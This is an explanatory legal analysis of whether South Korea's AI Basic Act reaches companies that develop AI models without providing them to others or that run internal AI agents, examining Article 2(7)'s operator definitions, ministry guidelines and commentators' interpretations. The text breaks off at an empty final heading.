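# South Korea's AI Basic Act and AI models that are developed but never provided to others

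## The AI Basic Act and the question of unreleased models

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general AI statute that has been in force since 22 January 2026. It combines state support for the AI industry with a smaller set of duties for companies that supply AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it. Most of those duties are to the people who receive a company's products. Suppose a company in Seoul trains a very powerful model and never sells it, opens it to the public or lends it to a partner, but its own researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and design its successor. Does the Act impose any duties on the company?

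An unreleased model here means a trained model that its developer has not made available to anyone outside its own organisation. The developer may only study the model, or may use it. An internal agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for the organisation that runs it and is not offered to outsiders. For instance, it might find a bug in a program, fix it and test the fix. A company can build internal agents on its own unreleased model or on a model it buys from someone else.

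The third idea is cumulative training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The Act's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet two other conditions. A model's training compute is the same whether or not its developer releases it, but much of the rest of the Act depends on someone providing something to someone else, which makes the Act awkward to apply to unreleased models.

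### The duties in outline

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) sorts the Act's regulatory articles into four groups: transparency, high-impact AI, safety, and local representatives for foreign firms. All four apply to "AI business operators", broadly those who develop and provide AI or offer products and services built on it.

Article 31, on transparency, requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to mark AI-generated output. The marking rules are looser for output that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot's replies, than for images or video that users can download and share, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

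High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) is AI in a listed field that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. In the English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), the listed fields include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of school pupils. An operator must check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm this. If the AI is high-impact, the operator needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, protection for users, human oversight and records of these measures. The Act also provides for assessments of the system's impact on people.

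The safety article (Article 32) covers high-performance AI, a category that begins at 10^26 FLOP. Operators of this AI must identify, assess and reduce risks, and maintain a system for managing them.

Article 36 requires some foreign operators with no address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration gives three alternative thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
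- AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

The requirement may also apply to a company that has paid a fine for defying an order from the ministry. A large foreign laboratory could meet the first threshold through worldwide sales of almost anything, but the thresholds apply only to a company that is already an AI business operator.

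The sanctions are light. Park puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and the ministry is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year.

In Park's literal translation, Articles 33(1) and 34(1) both open with the words "When providing", and the duties under Article 31 are owed to users. It is hard to see how any of these provisions applies to the company in Seoul as long as nobody outside receives anything from it. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, goes further. Its one-line summary of the Act says that the duties arise when an operator provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. But Article 32 identifies high-performance systems by their training compute, so the claim that its duties arise only when a system is provided needs its own argument from the text.

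Park has a more basic complaint. He reads most of the Act as protecting only users, meaning those who receive an AI product or service, while the impact assessment alone covers everyone a system might affect. He contrasts this with environmental law, which protects anyone a hazardous product may harm, not just its buyers. Park is mainly concerned with hospitals, banks and other businesses that deploy AI from an outside supplier, but his point seems to apply even more strongly to unreleased models. These have no users, so a law that protects users protects almost nobody from them, even where an accident inside the company could hurt people outside it. Park also chaired the subcommittee whose draft became a prototype for the government's own plan to amend the Act.

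### Versions of the Act and the Decree

According to Park, the ministry began working towards the Act in 2019, and an earlier consolidated bill lapsed in 2024 after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. A committee of the next National Assembly merged nineteen bills into one in November 2024. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members to pass the bill first and fix any incomplete parts by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024. Given this history, gaps in the Act are unsurprising, and its failure to mention a particular case is weak evidence that anyone decided to leave that case out.

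The government promulgated the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and it took effect a year later. Two amending acts followed before then: No. 21065 of 1 October 2025 and No. 21311 of 20 January 2026. The current law is the consolidated text under Act No. 21311, whose English headings appear under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

The January 2026 amendment came into force in two stages. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the reorganisation of the national AI strategy council and support for specialists applied from 22 January. The rest was delayed until 21 July to allow for detailed rules, and 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that it took effect that day. This second part promotes AI. For example, public bodies give AI products priority in procurement, and people who struggle to afford AI services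 can get help with the cost.

Under Article 22-2, a new provision, universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission, and the state can then support them with money and infrastructure. Shin & Kim describe this as a route to public support. Nothing in their account suggests that an ordinary company laboratory needs a permit to train a model.

The Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the Act's thresholds and procedures, went through drafts that are easy to confuse with the final text. The ministry published a first package of drafts in September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a client note from an American law firm, dates it to 8 September, while Park gives 17 September. The formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December, according to the timeline in Digital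 Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The President signed the final version, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026. It took effect the next day, except for provisions on digital medical devices, which took effect on 24 January.

For unreleased models, the most important difference between the September package and the law in force is in the safety duties. Baker Botts described a gateway for systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which suggests that a system could qualify in either of two ways. Under the final Decree, a system must meet all three conditions, of which compute is only the first. Some of that difference may come from the firm's paraphrase rather than from redrafting, but anyone who relies on the 2025 commentary will get the scope wrong. The same note lists deadlines for reporting to the ministry,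 such as three months after confirmation that a system is in scope and seven days after a serious incident. Those deadlines come from a separate ministry instrument that was still a draft in August 2026.

The ministry proposed changes to the Decree on 21 May 2026, to accompany the July provisions. The changes that Shin & Kim list deal with procurement, subsidies, venture funding and research institutes, and do not change the operators' duties.

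연 (2026) reports in *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* that on 13 October 2026 the cabinet cleared a training-data amendment to the Act, due to take effect in April 2027. Those who carry out government projects will have to supply the training data that the projects produce to the AI Hub, a public repository, unless trade secrets, personal data, copyright or national security prevent it. This duty appears to follow from taking part in a public project, so it could apply to a developer that never releases a model, although the developer would hand over data and not the model.

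Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Hyun and colleagues in the Democratic Party, would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Because its duties fall on operators, it would not by itself settle whether the Act covers a company that only runs agents for its own purposes. Another, from Kim Sung-won and colleagues in the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. Because this bill is based on the danger a model poses, it is more likely than the first to cover a model that stays in-house. Neither bill was law when 안 wrote in August.

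In November the national AI strategy council adopted a general rule that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing statutes before proposing new ones, with a separate law for defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). If Korea legislates for unreleased civilian models, it will therefore probably do so within the Basic Act.

### Which texts bind a company

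Baker Botts ranks the rules in four levels: the Act, the Enforcement Decree, ministry Notices, and Guidelines. The Act and the Decree bind companies directly.

A ministry uses a Notice (*gosi* in Korean) to set out how to carry out a duty. The General Act on Public Administration, reprinted in the government's legislative handbook, the *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), counts a notice as part of the law when a minister issues it under authority delegated by a statute or decree. A final Notice within the limits of Article 32 would therefore bind high-performance AI operators, but it could not make a company an operator if the Act's definition excludes that company.

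On 22 January 2026, the ministry published guidelines that explain these rules with examples, checklists and forms. They cover how to identify high-impact AI, operators' duties, impact assessments, transparency and advanced AI safety. The guidelines do not bind companies or judges, so a court deciding whether a company was an operator would start from the Act and could depart from the ministry's view.

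The most reassuring statements about private use come from explanations of the Act. In January 2026 the government said that a person who builds an image generator purely as a hobby or as a one-off is not an operator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a note by the law firm ZwillGen, describes one of the two operator categories as excluding internal use for experimentation, testing or reference. Article 2(7), which defines operators, does not explicitly state either exception, so a company that relies on them is relying on interpretations of "provide", though both may well be correct.

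The interpretation matters in practice because the ministry that writes the Guidelines also enforces the Act, and it would be odd for it to fine a company for following its advice. But the ministry can revise that advice without a vote in the Assembly. Park argues that it has already used "aggressive interpretation" to move businesses that deploy AI from the regulated group to the protected one without any change to the statute.

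Only the Korean text is law, and differences between the English versions can mislead. CSET's translators call the statute the "Framework Act", following official translation guidelines, but note that "Basic Act" is more literal. They translated the original Act No. 20676, so their version lacks the articles that the January 2026 amendment added. The ministry's English heading for Article 36 uses "domestic representative", while a bilingual list of the same headings, also under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), uses "domestic agent". This agent is a legal contact for a foreign company, not an AI agent.

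The names of the two kinds of operator vary most. Another law firm's overview, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), uses "AI development business operators" and "AI utilization business operators", while ZwillGen calls the second kind an "AI-using business operator". "Development operator" and "use operator" are shorter equivalents. Cooley warns that neither kind matches the "provider" or the "deployer" of the EU's AI Act, and that a company in either European role could be either kind of operator in Korea. A conclusion about an unreleased model under European law therefore cannot be assumed to hold under the Korean definition.

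## What it means to develop and provide AI

The ministry's rules put the safety duties on development operators, according to Park's comparison of the Act with the European law it is modelled on. Whether a company with an unreleased model has these duties therefore depends largely on whether it meets the brief definition of a development operator in Article 2(7) of the Act.

### The two tests in Article 2(7)

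To be an AI business operator, an organisation must run a business related to the AI industry and also be either a development operator or a use operator. CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, printed an English text of the article in its October 2025 comments on the draft Decree. That text defines operators as "any of the following" corporations, organisations, individuals and state bodies "engaged in a business related to the artificial intelligence industry", then lists the two kinds of operator. Park makes the link between the two conditions explicit, writing that operators do business of this sort "and fall under either" kind.

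Some summaries are unclear about whether every company in the AI industry is an operator. Eichen's ZwillGen note on the Act first describes an operator as any entity in AI-related business, then introduces the two kinds. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, follows the same order. This order could suggest that every AI company is an operator and that the two kinds only determine which duties it has. But Eichen also writes that the obligations fall on two types of entity, and neither summary mentions a third type for companies that fit neither description.

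In the English version from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, Article 2(6) defines the AI industry as the industry that "develops, manufactures, produces, or distributes" products using AI or AI technology, or that provides related services. The verbs are alternatives, so a company can be in the industry by developing alone. A laboratory that trains a model for its own researchers therefore seems to meet the first requirement for being an operator, especially as Article 2(7) requires only a business "related to" the industry. The laboratory could object that Article 2(6) is about developing products, and that a model nobody plans to sell is not a product. That argument is reasonable, but the laboratory rarely needs it, because being in the industry is not enough to make it an operator.

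It would also have to be a development operator. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter for the content industry, gives the Korean definition as 인공지능을 개발하여 제공하는 자 (word for word, "AI", "developing", "providing", "person"). The ending of 개발하여 (develop) links it to 제공하는 (provide), and the two verbs share a subject and an object, so the same person must develop AI and provide it. Drafters who wanted either activity to be enough would ordinarily have written 개발하거나 제공하는, "develops or provides".

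The English versions in Cooley, CCIA and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) all join the verbs "develop" and "provide" with "and". The labels are less reliable than the definitions, since CCIA and Shin & Kim both shorten the term to "developer", which omits providing, the part that matters most for an unreleased model.

A likely reason the Act counts developers as part of the industry but not as operators is that the definition of the industry also serves the promotional part of the Act. A start-up still building its first product is an obvious candidate for state support, while most of the operators' duties have little to apply to until it supplies something.

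Korean legislators have considered a definition of "developer" that does not require providing AI to others. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* reproduces a separate bill, whose number places it in the 2020 to 2024 Assembly. The bill defines a developer of high-risk AI as someone who "engages in economic activities related to the development" of such AI. A company that kept its model to itself could well meet that definition. The bill is weak evidence of what the Basic Act's drafters intended, but it shows that they could easily have covered development alone.

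The same analysis applies to foreign laboratories. Article 4(1) extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that an indirect effect might be enough, even if nobody places an AI system on the Korean market. But Article 4(1) does not change the definition of an operator, so a laboratory in California that provides AI to nobody is no more a development operator than one in Seoul.

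### What counts as developing

Eichen reports that, under the Decree and the Guidelines, "develop" covers both creating a system and modifying one in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that downloads someone else's model and heavily retrains it may therefore have developed AI.

A company that outsources development may also count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that only the bank will use. If the bank directs the design, the bank is probably the developer, and it hasn't provided the model to anyone. If the contractor makes the design decisions and delivers a finished model, the contractor seems to have developed AI and provided it to the bank. The contractor could then be a development operator even though the model never leaves the bank. If the contract is vague, it may be hard to establish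 who controlled the work.

For high-impact AI, the Guidelines treat a use operator as a developer if it fundamentally changes the AI it received. According to Eichen, the test is how closely the system still resembles the original, considering whether its purpose has changed and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. One of the ministry's examples is a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. The draft Notice has separate tests of modification for high-performance AI.

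Park appears to disagree. He writes that neither the Act nor the Guidelines explain how roles shift when someone substantially changes a system or gives it a new purpose. CCIA had asked for a rule on this in October 2025, proposing that a business that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use should become its developer. The factors Eichen lists look like at least a partial answer, so Park's statement seems too strong if taken literally. He may mean that the rules do not cover what happens to the original developer's duties. The national AI strategy council also seems to find the rules incomplete, since Park reports that it tells the ministry, in its action plan, to identify the responsible party after a material modification.

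This dispute matters less for unreleased models. A broad meaning of "develop" increases the number of developers, but a company that retrains a model and keeps the result is not a development operator unless it provides the model to someone.

### What counts as providing

Neither Park nor Eichen mentions a definition of "provide" in the Act, the Decree or the Guidelines. Park's silence is good evidence that the Act does not define the word, because he argues at length about whom the term "use operator" covers, and a definition would have been central to that argument. If the ministry has defined the word anywhere, a likely place is the key terms section of *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, its guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators. A definition there would be non-binding and might soon change, since the ministry adopted a revised version of another guideline on 29 January 2026, one week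 after releasing the first version (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines*, 2026).

The Act does not define "provide", so the best guides are ordinary usage and the rest of Article 2(7). In ordinary Korean, 제공 means giving or supplying something to someone. Article 2(7) describes a use operator as a business that builds its product or service on AI that a development operator has provided. "Provide" must therefore include supplying AI to another business that uses it. The recipient need not be a member of the public, and one recipient may be enough.

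The term is also somewhat broader because a development operator provides "AI", whereas a use operator provides "AI products" or "AI services". A developer can therefore provide AI before it has a finished product, and perhaps before it has any users in the statutory sense.

A court may be unwilling to go much further than that. Park describes a 2023 case in which the communications regulator had penalised Facebook for rerouting Korean users' connections in a way that lowered service quality. The Supreme Court cancelled the sanctions because the rerouting was not the kind of harm to users' interests that the telecommunications law prohibited. The case concerned a different statute, but it suggests that a Korean regulator cannot count on the courts to accept a broad reading of its powers.

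### Between keeping a model and launching it

The ministry does not appear to have ruled on most cases between keeping a model in-house and launching it publicly, so the answers have to come mainly from the wording of the law.

#### Free access

Offering AI for free can still count as providing it, because Article 2(7) does not mention a price. Shin & Kim's examples of development operators are Naver, for its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, for ChatGPT, which many people use without paying. The government's exception for hobbyists seems to depend on whether someone is running a business, so a company that offers a free chatbot to attract customers could not rely on it. It is less clear whether the definition covers a charity that gives a model away. The definition includes "organisations" as well as corporations, which suggests that charitable status alone does not exclude a charity, but the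 charity could still argue that its work is not a business related to the AI industry.

#### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. People who download the weights receive the AI itself, so publishing them almost certainly counts as providing AI.

In criticizing the Guidelines, Park also assumes that publishing a model's weights counts as providing it. The Guidelines require development operators to give use operators information and training, which he points out is hard for a developer that posts its weights on a public repository such as Hugging Face. According to Park, the council also asks the ministry in its action plan to recalibrate the obligations for open-weight models where their deployers can be identified. That request would make little sense if publishing weights were not provision.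 However, neither Park's criticism nor the action plan is a ruling, and the ministry may yet reduce these developers' obligations.

Publishing a model's test scores or a paper about it does not count as providing the model, because readers learn about it without receiving it. A developer whose weights are stolen has probably not provided the model either, because "provide" describes something the developer does.

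#### A subsidiary

Article 2(7) lists corporations, and a subsidiary is a separate corporation from its parent. On a literal reading, a parent that gives its subsidiary a model has provided AI to someone else, while a company that passes a model from one department to another has not. This could matter to a business group whose laboratory and factories belong to different companies.

If the sister company sells a service built on the model, a court would probably treat the transfer within the group as provision, even if the group argued that supplying a sister company is internal use in practice. Otherwise, the group could sell AI to the public through two companies that both fall outside the definition. A use operator is someone who uses AI that a development operator has provided. If the transfer did not count as provision, the laboratory would not be a development operator, so the company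 selling the service would not be a use operator.

If the subsidiary uses the model only for its own work, this argument no longer applies. A literal reading still suggests that the transfer is provision, but a court could reasonably decide that the Act does not cover transfers within a group. Park, Eichen and Shin & Kim do not discuss this, and a cautious company would not assume that in-house use includes use by other companies in its group.

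#### A research partner

If a company gives a university a copy of its model for a joint study, it seems to "provide" the model in the ordinary sense of the word, because the university is a separate organisation and can use it. Payment isn't necessary, and a confidentiality agreement only limits what the university may do with its copy.

The company has a better argument if the two organisations built the model together. The Guidelines' rule on outsourcing is based on control over the design, so by analogy two partners that share that control might both be developers. Each would then have its own developed model, and neither would have provided it to the other. This argument extends the ministry's rule to a situation it does not address, and it would not help a company that trained the model alone and brought in the university afterwards.

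The university's later conduct could also settle whether the company provided AI. According to Eichen, a use operator can obtain AI from a developer directly or indirectly. If the university builds a public service on the model, the company will find it hard to deny that it provided the AI behind that service, unless the university went beyond what the company had allowed.

#### A closed trial

Whether giving outside testers access counts as provision probably depends more on why they have it than on how many testers there are. Suppose twenty customers use a new model in their own work for a month and send back comments. They receive AI and benefit from it, which looks like provision even if the company calls it a test in the contract. Now suppose the company pays five security specialists to look for ways to make the model misbehave, using accounts that the company can close at any time.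 They are working for the developer, and it would be odd to say they receive a service from it.

Two pieces of indirect evidence help the developer in the second case. One is the exclusion for internal testing that Eichen describes. It concerns use operators and does not directly cover a development operator or outside testers, but it suggests that testing is not the ministry's main concern. The other is the advance check for high-impact AI under Article 33(1). Future of Privacy Forum presumes that "in advance" means before the product goes live or reaches the market. If that is right, "providing" a product means something close to releasing it, and a trial before release is only preparation for providing it.

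This reading has limits, because a developer could call a commercial launch a trial and keep it going for a year. Most closed trials probably fall between the two examples, with outsiders who test the model and also get some use out of it. The text is unclear about these trials.

#### Evaluation by the state

*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the action plan of the national AI strategy council (국가인공지능전략위원회), includes securing AI models as one of its twelve strategic areas. Under the national foundation-model project, a company might give the state an otherwise unreleased model for evaluators to score, which raises the question of whether the company has provided AI.

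The state can be a recipient. Article 35(2), in Park's translation, deals with state agencies that intend to use products or services built on high-impact AI. An evaluator, however, only measures the model's performance. The Act also uses a separate verb, "submit", for operators giving their safety results to the minister under Article 32(2). Handing over a model for a fixed round of tests seems closer to submitting it than to providing it, although that article is about results, not models.

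The terms of the company's agreement with the government could change the answer. If the state is allowed to keep the model and share it with other agencies, the company has supplied AI for someone else's use. If the company has to publish the weights as a condition of funding, it becomes a development operator like any other publisher.

### A public research institute that keeps its model

State bodies can be operators too. CCIA's text of Article 2(7) includes "national agencies, etc.", and Park's summary includes government and municipal agencies and public institutions. CSET's translation of Article 2(4) groups such bodies under the term "National Institutions", which covers the national and local governments and public institutions under Article 4 of the Act on the Operation of Public Institutions.

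Suppose a public research institute trains a large language model with government money and lets only its own staff use it. The institute is a type of body the Act can cover, because it is a public institution or, if not, a corporation or organisation.

It is less clear whether the institute runs a business related to the AI industry. The Future of Privacy Forum says that the Act applies to public bodies that develop, provide or use AI "in a business-related context", which might exclude pure research. But the Korean word for "operator", 사업자, contains 사업, which can mean a public programme as well as a commercial business. The institute would therefore be unwise to assume that the Act does not cover it because it makes no profit.

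A public body that has developed a model but not provided it to anyone is not a development operator, so it does not have a development operator's obligations. It would be a use operator only if it offered others a product or service built on another developer's AI. Nothing in the published translations of Article 2(7) sets a different test for the state, although Future of Privacy Forum's summary, which refers to "development, provision, or use", might suggest that development alone is enough to make a public body an operator.

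The January 2026 amendment does not seem to change this. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of headings includes a new Article 22-3 on research institutions "for securing artificial intelligence technology", in the chapter on developing the technology and the industry. An institute does not become an operator merely because the state founded it under that article. But an institute meant to secure technology for the country may well have to pass its models on. If it gives one to a company to use, it has probably provided AI. A transfer to the ministry that funds it is harder to classify, because the Act names national agencies and public institutions separately but does not say whether they count as outsiders to each other.

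### The organisation that has never provided any AI

The company in Seoul is in the same position as the institute. If it has trained models for years and has never supplied AI to anyone outside, it is probably part of the AI industry, but it is not a development operator, regardless of how large or dangerous its models are. A company that sells one model and keeps another is different because it is already an operator.

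The main objection concerns companies that intend to provide AI but have not yet done so. Article 31(1), in Park's translation, requires an operator that "intends to provide" certain products to notify users in advance, and Article 33(1) also requires a check beforehand. If a company becomes an operator only when it first provides something, a start-up would have neither duty before its first launch, while an established competitor would have both. The National Assembly probably did not want that. A court could solve the problem by reading "provides" in Article 2(7) to include preparing to provide.

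A simpler solution is to leave the definition alone. The start-up becomes an operator when it launches, and it is in breach from that day if it has not already given the notice and done the check. This also fits the wording better, since the drafters wrote "intends to provide" in Article 31(1) but not in the definition of a development operator.

Neither solution affects a company that has no plans to release its model. A company that has announced a launch date but has never provided any AI would already be an operator under the broader reading, but would become one only at launch under the simpler reading.

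## In-house use and internal agents

A company that has never provided AI to others could still fall under the Act as a use operator, the other kind of operator in Article 2(7). This matters most for internal agents, because a company can run them on a model bought from someone else.

### Use operators and users

The Act's Korean text, which the ministry reprints in its guideline on operators' duties, defines a use operator as a company that uses AI provided by a development operator and provides an AI product or service of its own. Shin & Kim give the example of Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on AI models.

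Article 2(8) defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. The Korean text uses matching terms for a use operator, 제공하는 자 (one who provides), and a user, 제공받는 자 (one who receives what another provides), so it is hard to see how a company could be a use operator without having a user. Article 2(9) separately defines affected persons as those whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service, and they need not have received it themselves.

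In its guideline, the ministry also describes an AI product as an AI system or a product that has one as a component, including a device that connects to AI over a network. It describes an AI service as making AI available for someone to use, for instance to analyse information or create content. An internal agent would be an AI product if the company sold it. It is less clear whether a company provides anything to anyone by running the agent for itself.

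### The ministry's exclusion of internal use

The ministry's guidance mostly favours companies that use AI in-house. According to Park, use operators under page 14 of the ministry's High-Impact AI Determination Guideline of January 2026 are those who deliver products that perform an AI function for users or provide AI-based services for users. The guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop the products or services their own business needs, and companies that offer only the results of using AI. Park cites the version from before the 29 January revision, so a company that relies on the exact wording should check the revised text.

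The exclusion for internal use is narrower than it sounds. An agent that writes code for the company's next product fits it well, but an agent that runs the payroll is not obviously developing a product or service. Eichen instead describes the exclusion as covering experimentation, testing and reference, which would not include payroll either. This probably does not matter much, because a company needs the exclusion only if it would otherwise meet the definition, and a payroll agent does not seem to provide an AI service to anyone.

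One answer in the ministry's guideline on operators' duties is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. It concerns whether a company that buys a system from a development operator and merely operates it still needs a risk management plan. The ministry says that use operators must plan for operating risks too, although they can adopt the developer's measures if they have not significantly changed the system's functions. Taken alone, this could make every business customer a use operator. The ministry more likely meant a company that operates the system as a service for others, since the answer concerns what use operators must do, not who is one. But the ministry could have been clearer, because "merely operates" also describes a hospital using software it has bought.

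### The hiring example

Park illustrates the consequences of the ministry's interpretation with an example about hiring software. Company A develops the software, company B resells it, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies for a job at C.

| Party | Role under the EU's AI Act | Role under the ministry's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider | Development operator and use operator |
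| B, reseller | Distributor | Use operator |
| C, hiring company | Deployer | User |
| D, applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

The EU's law gives A and C duties to protect D, whereas the ministry's interpretation gives A and B duties to protect C, the company that decides whether D gets the job. Under the ministry's guideline, use operators should also try to compensate users after an incident, which Park considers excessive where the user is a business with a contract it can enforce. CCIA (2025) had asked the ministry to reserve the word "user" for the final recipient of AI and to exclude businesses that build AI into their own services, but many businesses are still users under the ministry's interpretation.

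D's only protection is the impact assessment, which operators only have to make an effort to carry out. Park notes that the ministry also recommends considering affected persons when the AI directly affects someone other than the user. He thinks this causes confusion, because the Act itself refers to protecting users.

Suppose C builds the software itself and uses it only to fill its own vacancies. C has not provided the software to anyone, so C is neither a development operator nor a use operator. D faces the same automated decision, but no operator now has a duty to attempt even the impact assessment. Park does not discuss this case, but the result seems to follow from the ministry's interpretation. The answer might change if the software interviewed D through a chatbot, because D would then be using the AI and could claim to have received a service.

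### Park's objection

Park thinks the ministry has misread the definition. He writes that before the guidelines, the phrase "by use of" had led people to think a use operator was a deployer, meaning a business that uses AI in its work. The ministry gave more weight to the words about providing AI products or services because it was concerned about burdening every industry that uses AI. Park replies that "use operator" and "by use of" are both unnatural descriptions of a developer or a reseller, and that the legislature more plausibly had deployers in mind, since it modelled the Act on the EU's.

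Park's objection is strongest for B, which passes the software on unchanged and does not use it in the ordinary sense. The ministry's interpretation also fits A awkwardly, because A would have to be both the development operator that provides the AI and the business that uses it. But a company like Wrtn fits the whole definition, because it uses another firm's model and provides a service to the public. Park's own interpretation is harder to apply to C, which uses AI but does not obviously provide an AI service to the people it rejects. It fits a hospital more easily, since patients might be said to receive a service that includes an AI diagnosis.

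Even if a court agreed with Park, it would probably not treat a company as a use operator merely for running internal agents. The definition he is interpreting requires the company to provide an AI product or service, and his own translation includes that requirement. His description of deployers, taken alone, is broader and would cover a company whose agent fixes bugs in its own code. A court could give more weight to "by use of" and hold that a hospital is a use operator because it serves patients with AI. But to cover the company with the bug-fixing agent, it would have to ignore the requirement to provide anything, and Park does not argue for that.

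Unlike reinterpretation, an amendment to the Act could impose duties on a company that uses AI agents internally and provides nothing to others, if the Assembly defined a deployer as anyone who uses AI in its work. According to Park, the national AI strategy council has asked the ministry to change the protected person from "user" to "affected person" and to clarify how duties divide among developers, distributors and deployers. Public-sector deployers will face a similar duty sooner, because a separate statute, the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration, will require them to carry out AI impact assessments from 28 February 2027.

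### Three kinds of internal agent

#### An agent on the company's own unreleased model

If the company in Seoul builds an in-house coding agent on a model it has never released, it is not a use operator, for two separate reasons. It provides no AI product or service, and it uses AI that no development operator has provided, because it has kept the model to itself. Both reasons come from the wording of Article 2(7), so the result would be the same if the ministry withdrew its guideline.

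Selling a different model would make the company an operator, but it still wouldn't be providing the coding agent, so duties that apply only to what an operator provides wouldn't cover the agent.

#### An agent on another firm's model

If the company instead buys access to a model, it meets more of the definition of a use operator, because it uses AI that a development operator has provided. It falls outside the definition only because it provides no AI product or service. It therefore relies more on the ministry's view of internal use, although the wording of the definition still favours the company.

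A company that buys the model is also a user, like the hiring company in Park's example. Even a bank that runs thousands of purchased agents is legally a customer that the supplier must protect.

#### An agent whose code or research is sold

Selling an agent's work is less clear-cut than using it internally, because the company provides something to others. If an agent writes an accounting program that contains no AI and the company sells it, the company is offering only a result of using AI, so the ministry's exclusion applies. Shin & Kim apply the same rule to a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and conclude that the YouTuber is a user. A list of promising drug molecules would also be a result of using AI, even if an unreleased model had produced it.

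The company would lose this protection if the accounting program included the agent or sent customers' questions to it over the internet, because the program would then be an AI product. If the agent designed a new AI model that the company trained and sold, the company would be a development operator, even if it had never provided the agent itself to anyone else.

Services are harder to classify. Suppose clients send in research questions and receive reports. If an analyst plans the work, uses the agent for parts of it and checks the findings, the clients are buying research and the agent is one of the analyst's tools. If the agent answers every client automatically within minutes, the clients are in effect using AI, even though they receive only a report.

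An example on page 16 of the Determination Guideline, which Shin & Kim reproduce, gives this distinction some support. In the example, AI makes actors look younger on screen. The firm that develops the core technology is a development operator, a firm that adapts it and offers a de-aging service to film-makers is a use operator, and the film producer is a user. The de-aging firm might deliver only altered footage, which is also a result of using AI, yet the ministry counts it as a use operator. It seems to differ from the film producer in that its customer pays for the AI function itself, while a cinema audience pays for a film.

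A company that is already an operator must label AI output under Article 31(2) when it provides a product that uses generative AI, and software written by an agent could be described as such a product. But the company probably does not act as an operator when it sells ordinary software. Shin & Kim note that the duties depend on each business's role and structure, which supports assessing each product separately. Where the line falls may change, since the council has asked the ministry to clarify how closely an output must be connected to a use operator's AI product or service before disclosure duties apply.

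### Employees and group companies as users

If employees counted as users, the ministry's exclusion of internal use would cover very little, because staff instruct almost every internal agent and receive its work. In Park's example, the user is the hiring company, not the recruiters who operate the software. Because a company can act only through people, an employee who uses an agent to do the company's work is better seen as part of the company than as its customer. The same reasoning should usually cover a contractor who works under the company's direction, although the argument is weaker because a contractor is legally an outsider.

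It is also weaker when the AI serves an employee's own purposes. If a company gives its staff a counselling chatbot for private use, they receive a service much as the public would, and the company could be a use operator if it built the chatbot on a supplier's model. By contrast, staff whom an agent scores for promotion are subject to its judgments but do not receive its services, so they are more naturally affected persons than users.

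A group company can be a user more easily than an employee can, because it is a separate corporation. Suppose a parent buys access to a model, builds an accounting agent on it and runs the agent for its subsidiaries. On a literal reading, the parent is a use operator and each subsidiary is a user. The ministry's exclusion is for products and services that a company needs for its own business, and it would have to be read broadly to include a subsidiary's bookkeeping. It would be safer for each subsidiary to buy an agent directly from an outside supplier, because each would then be a user and the agent would not make any company in the group an operator.

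### The duties that fall away

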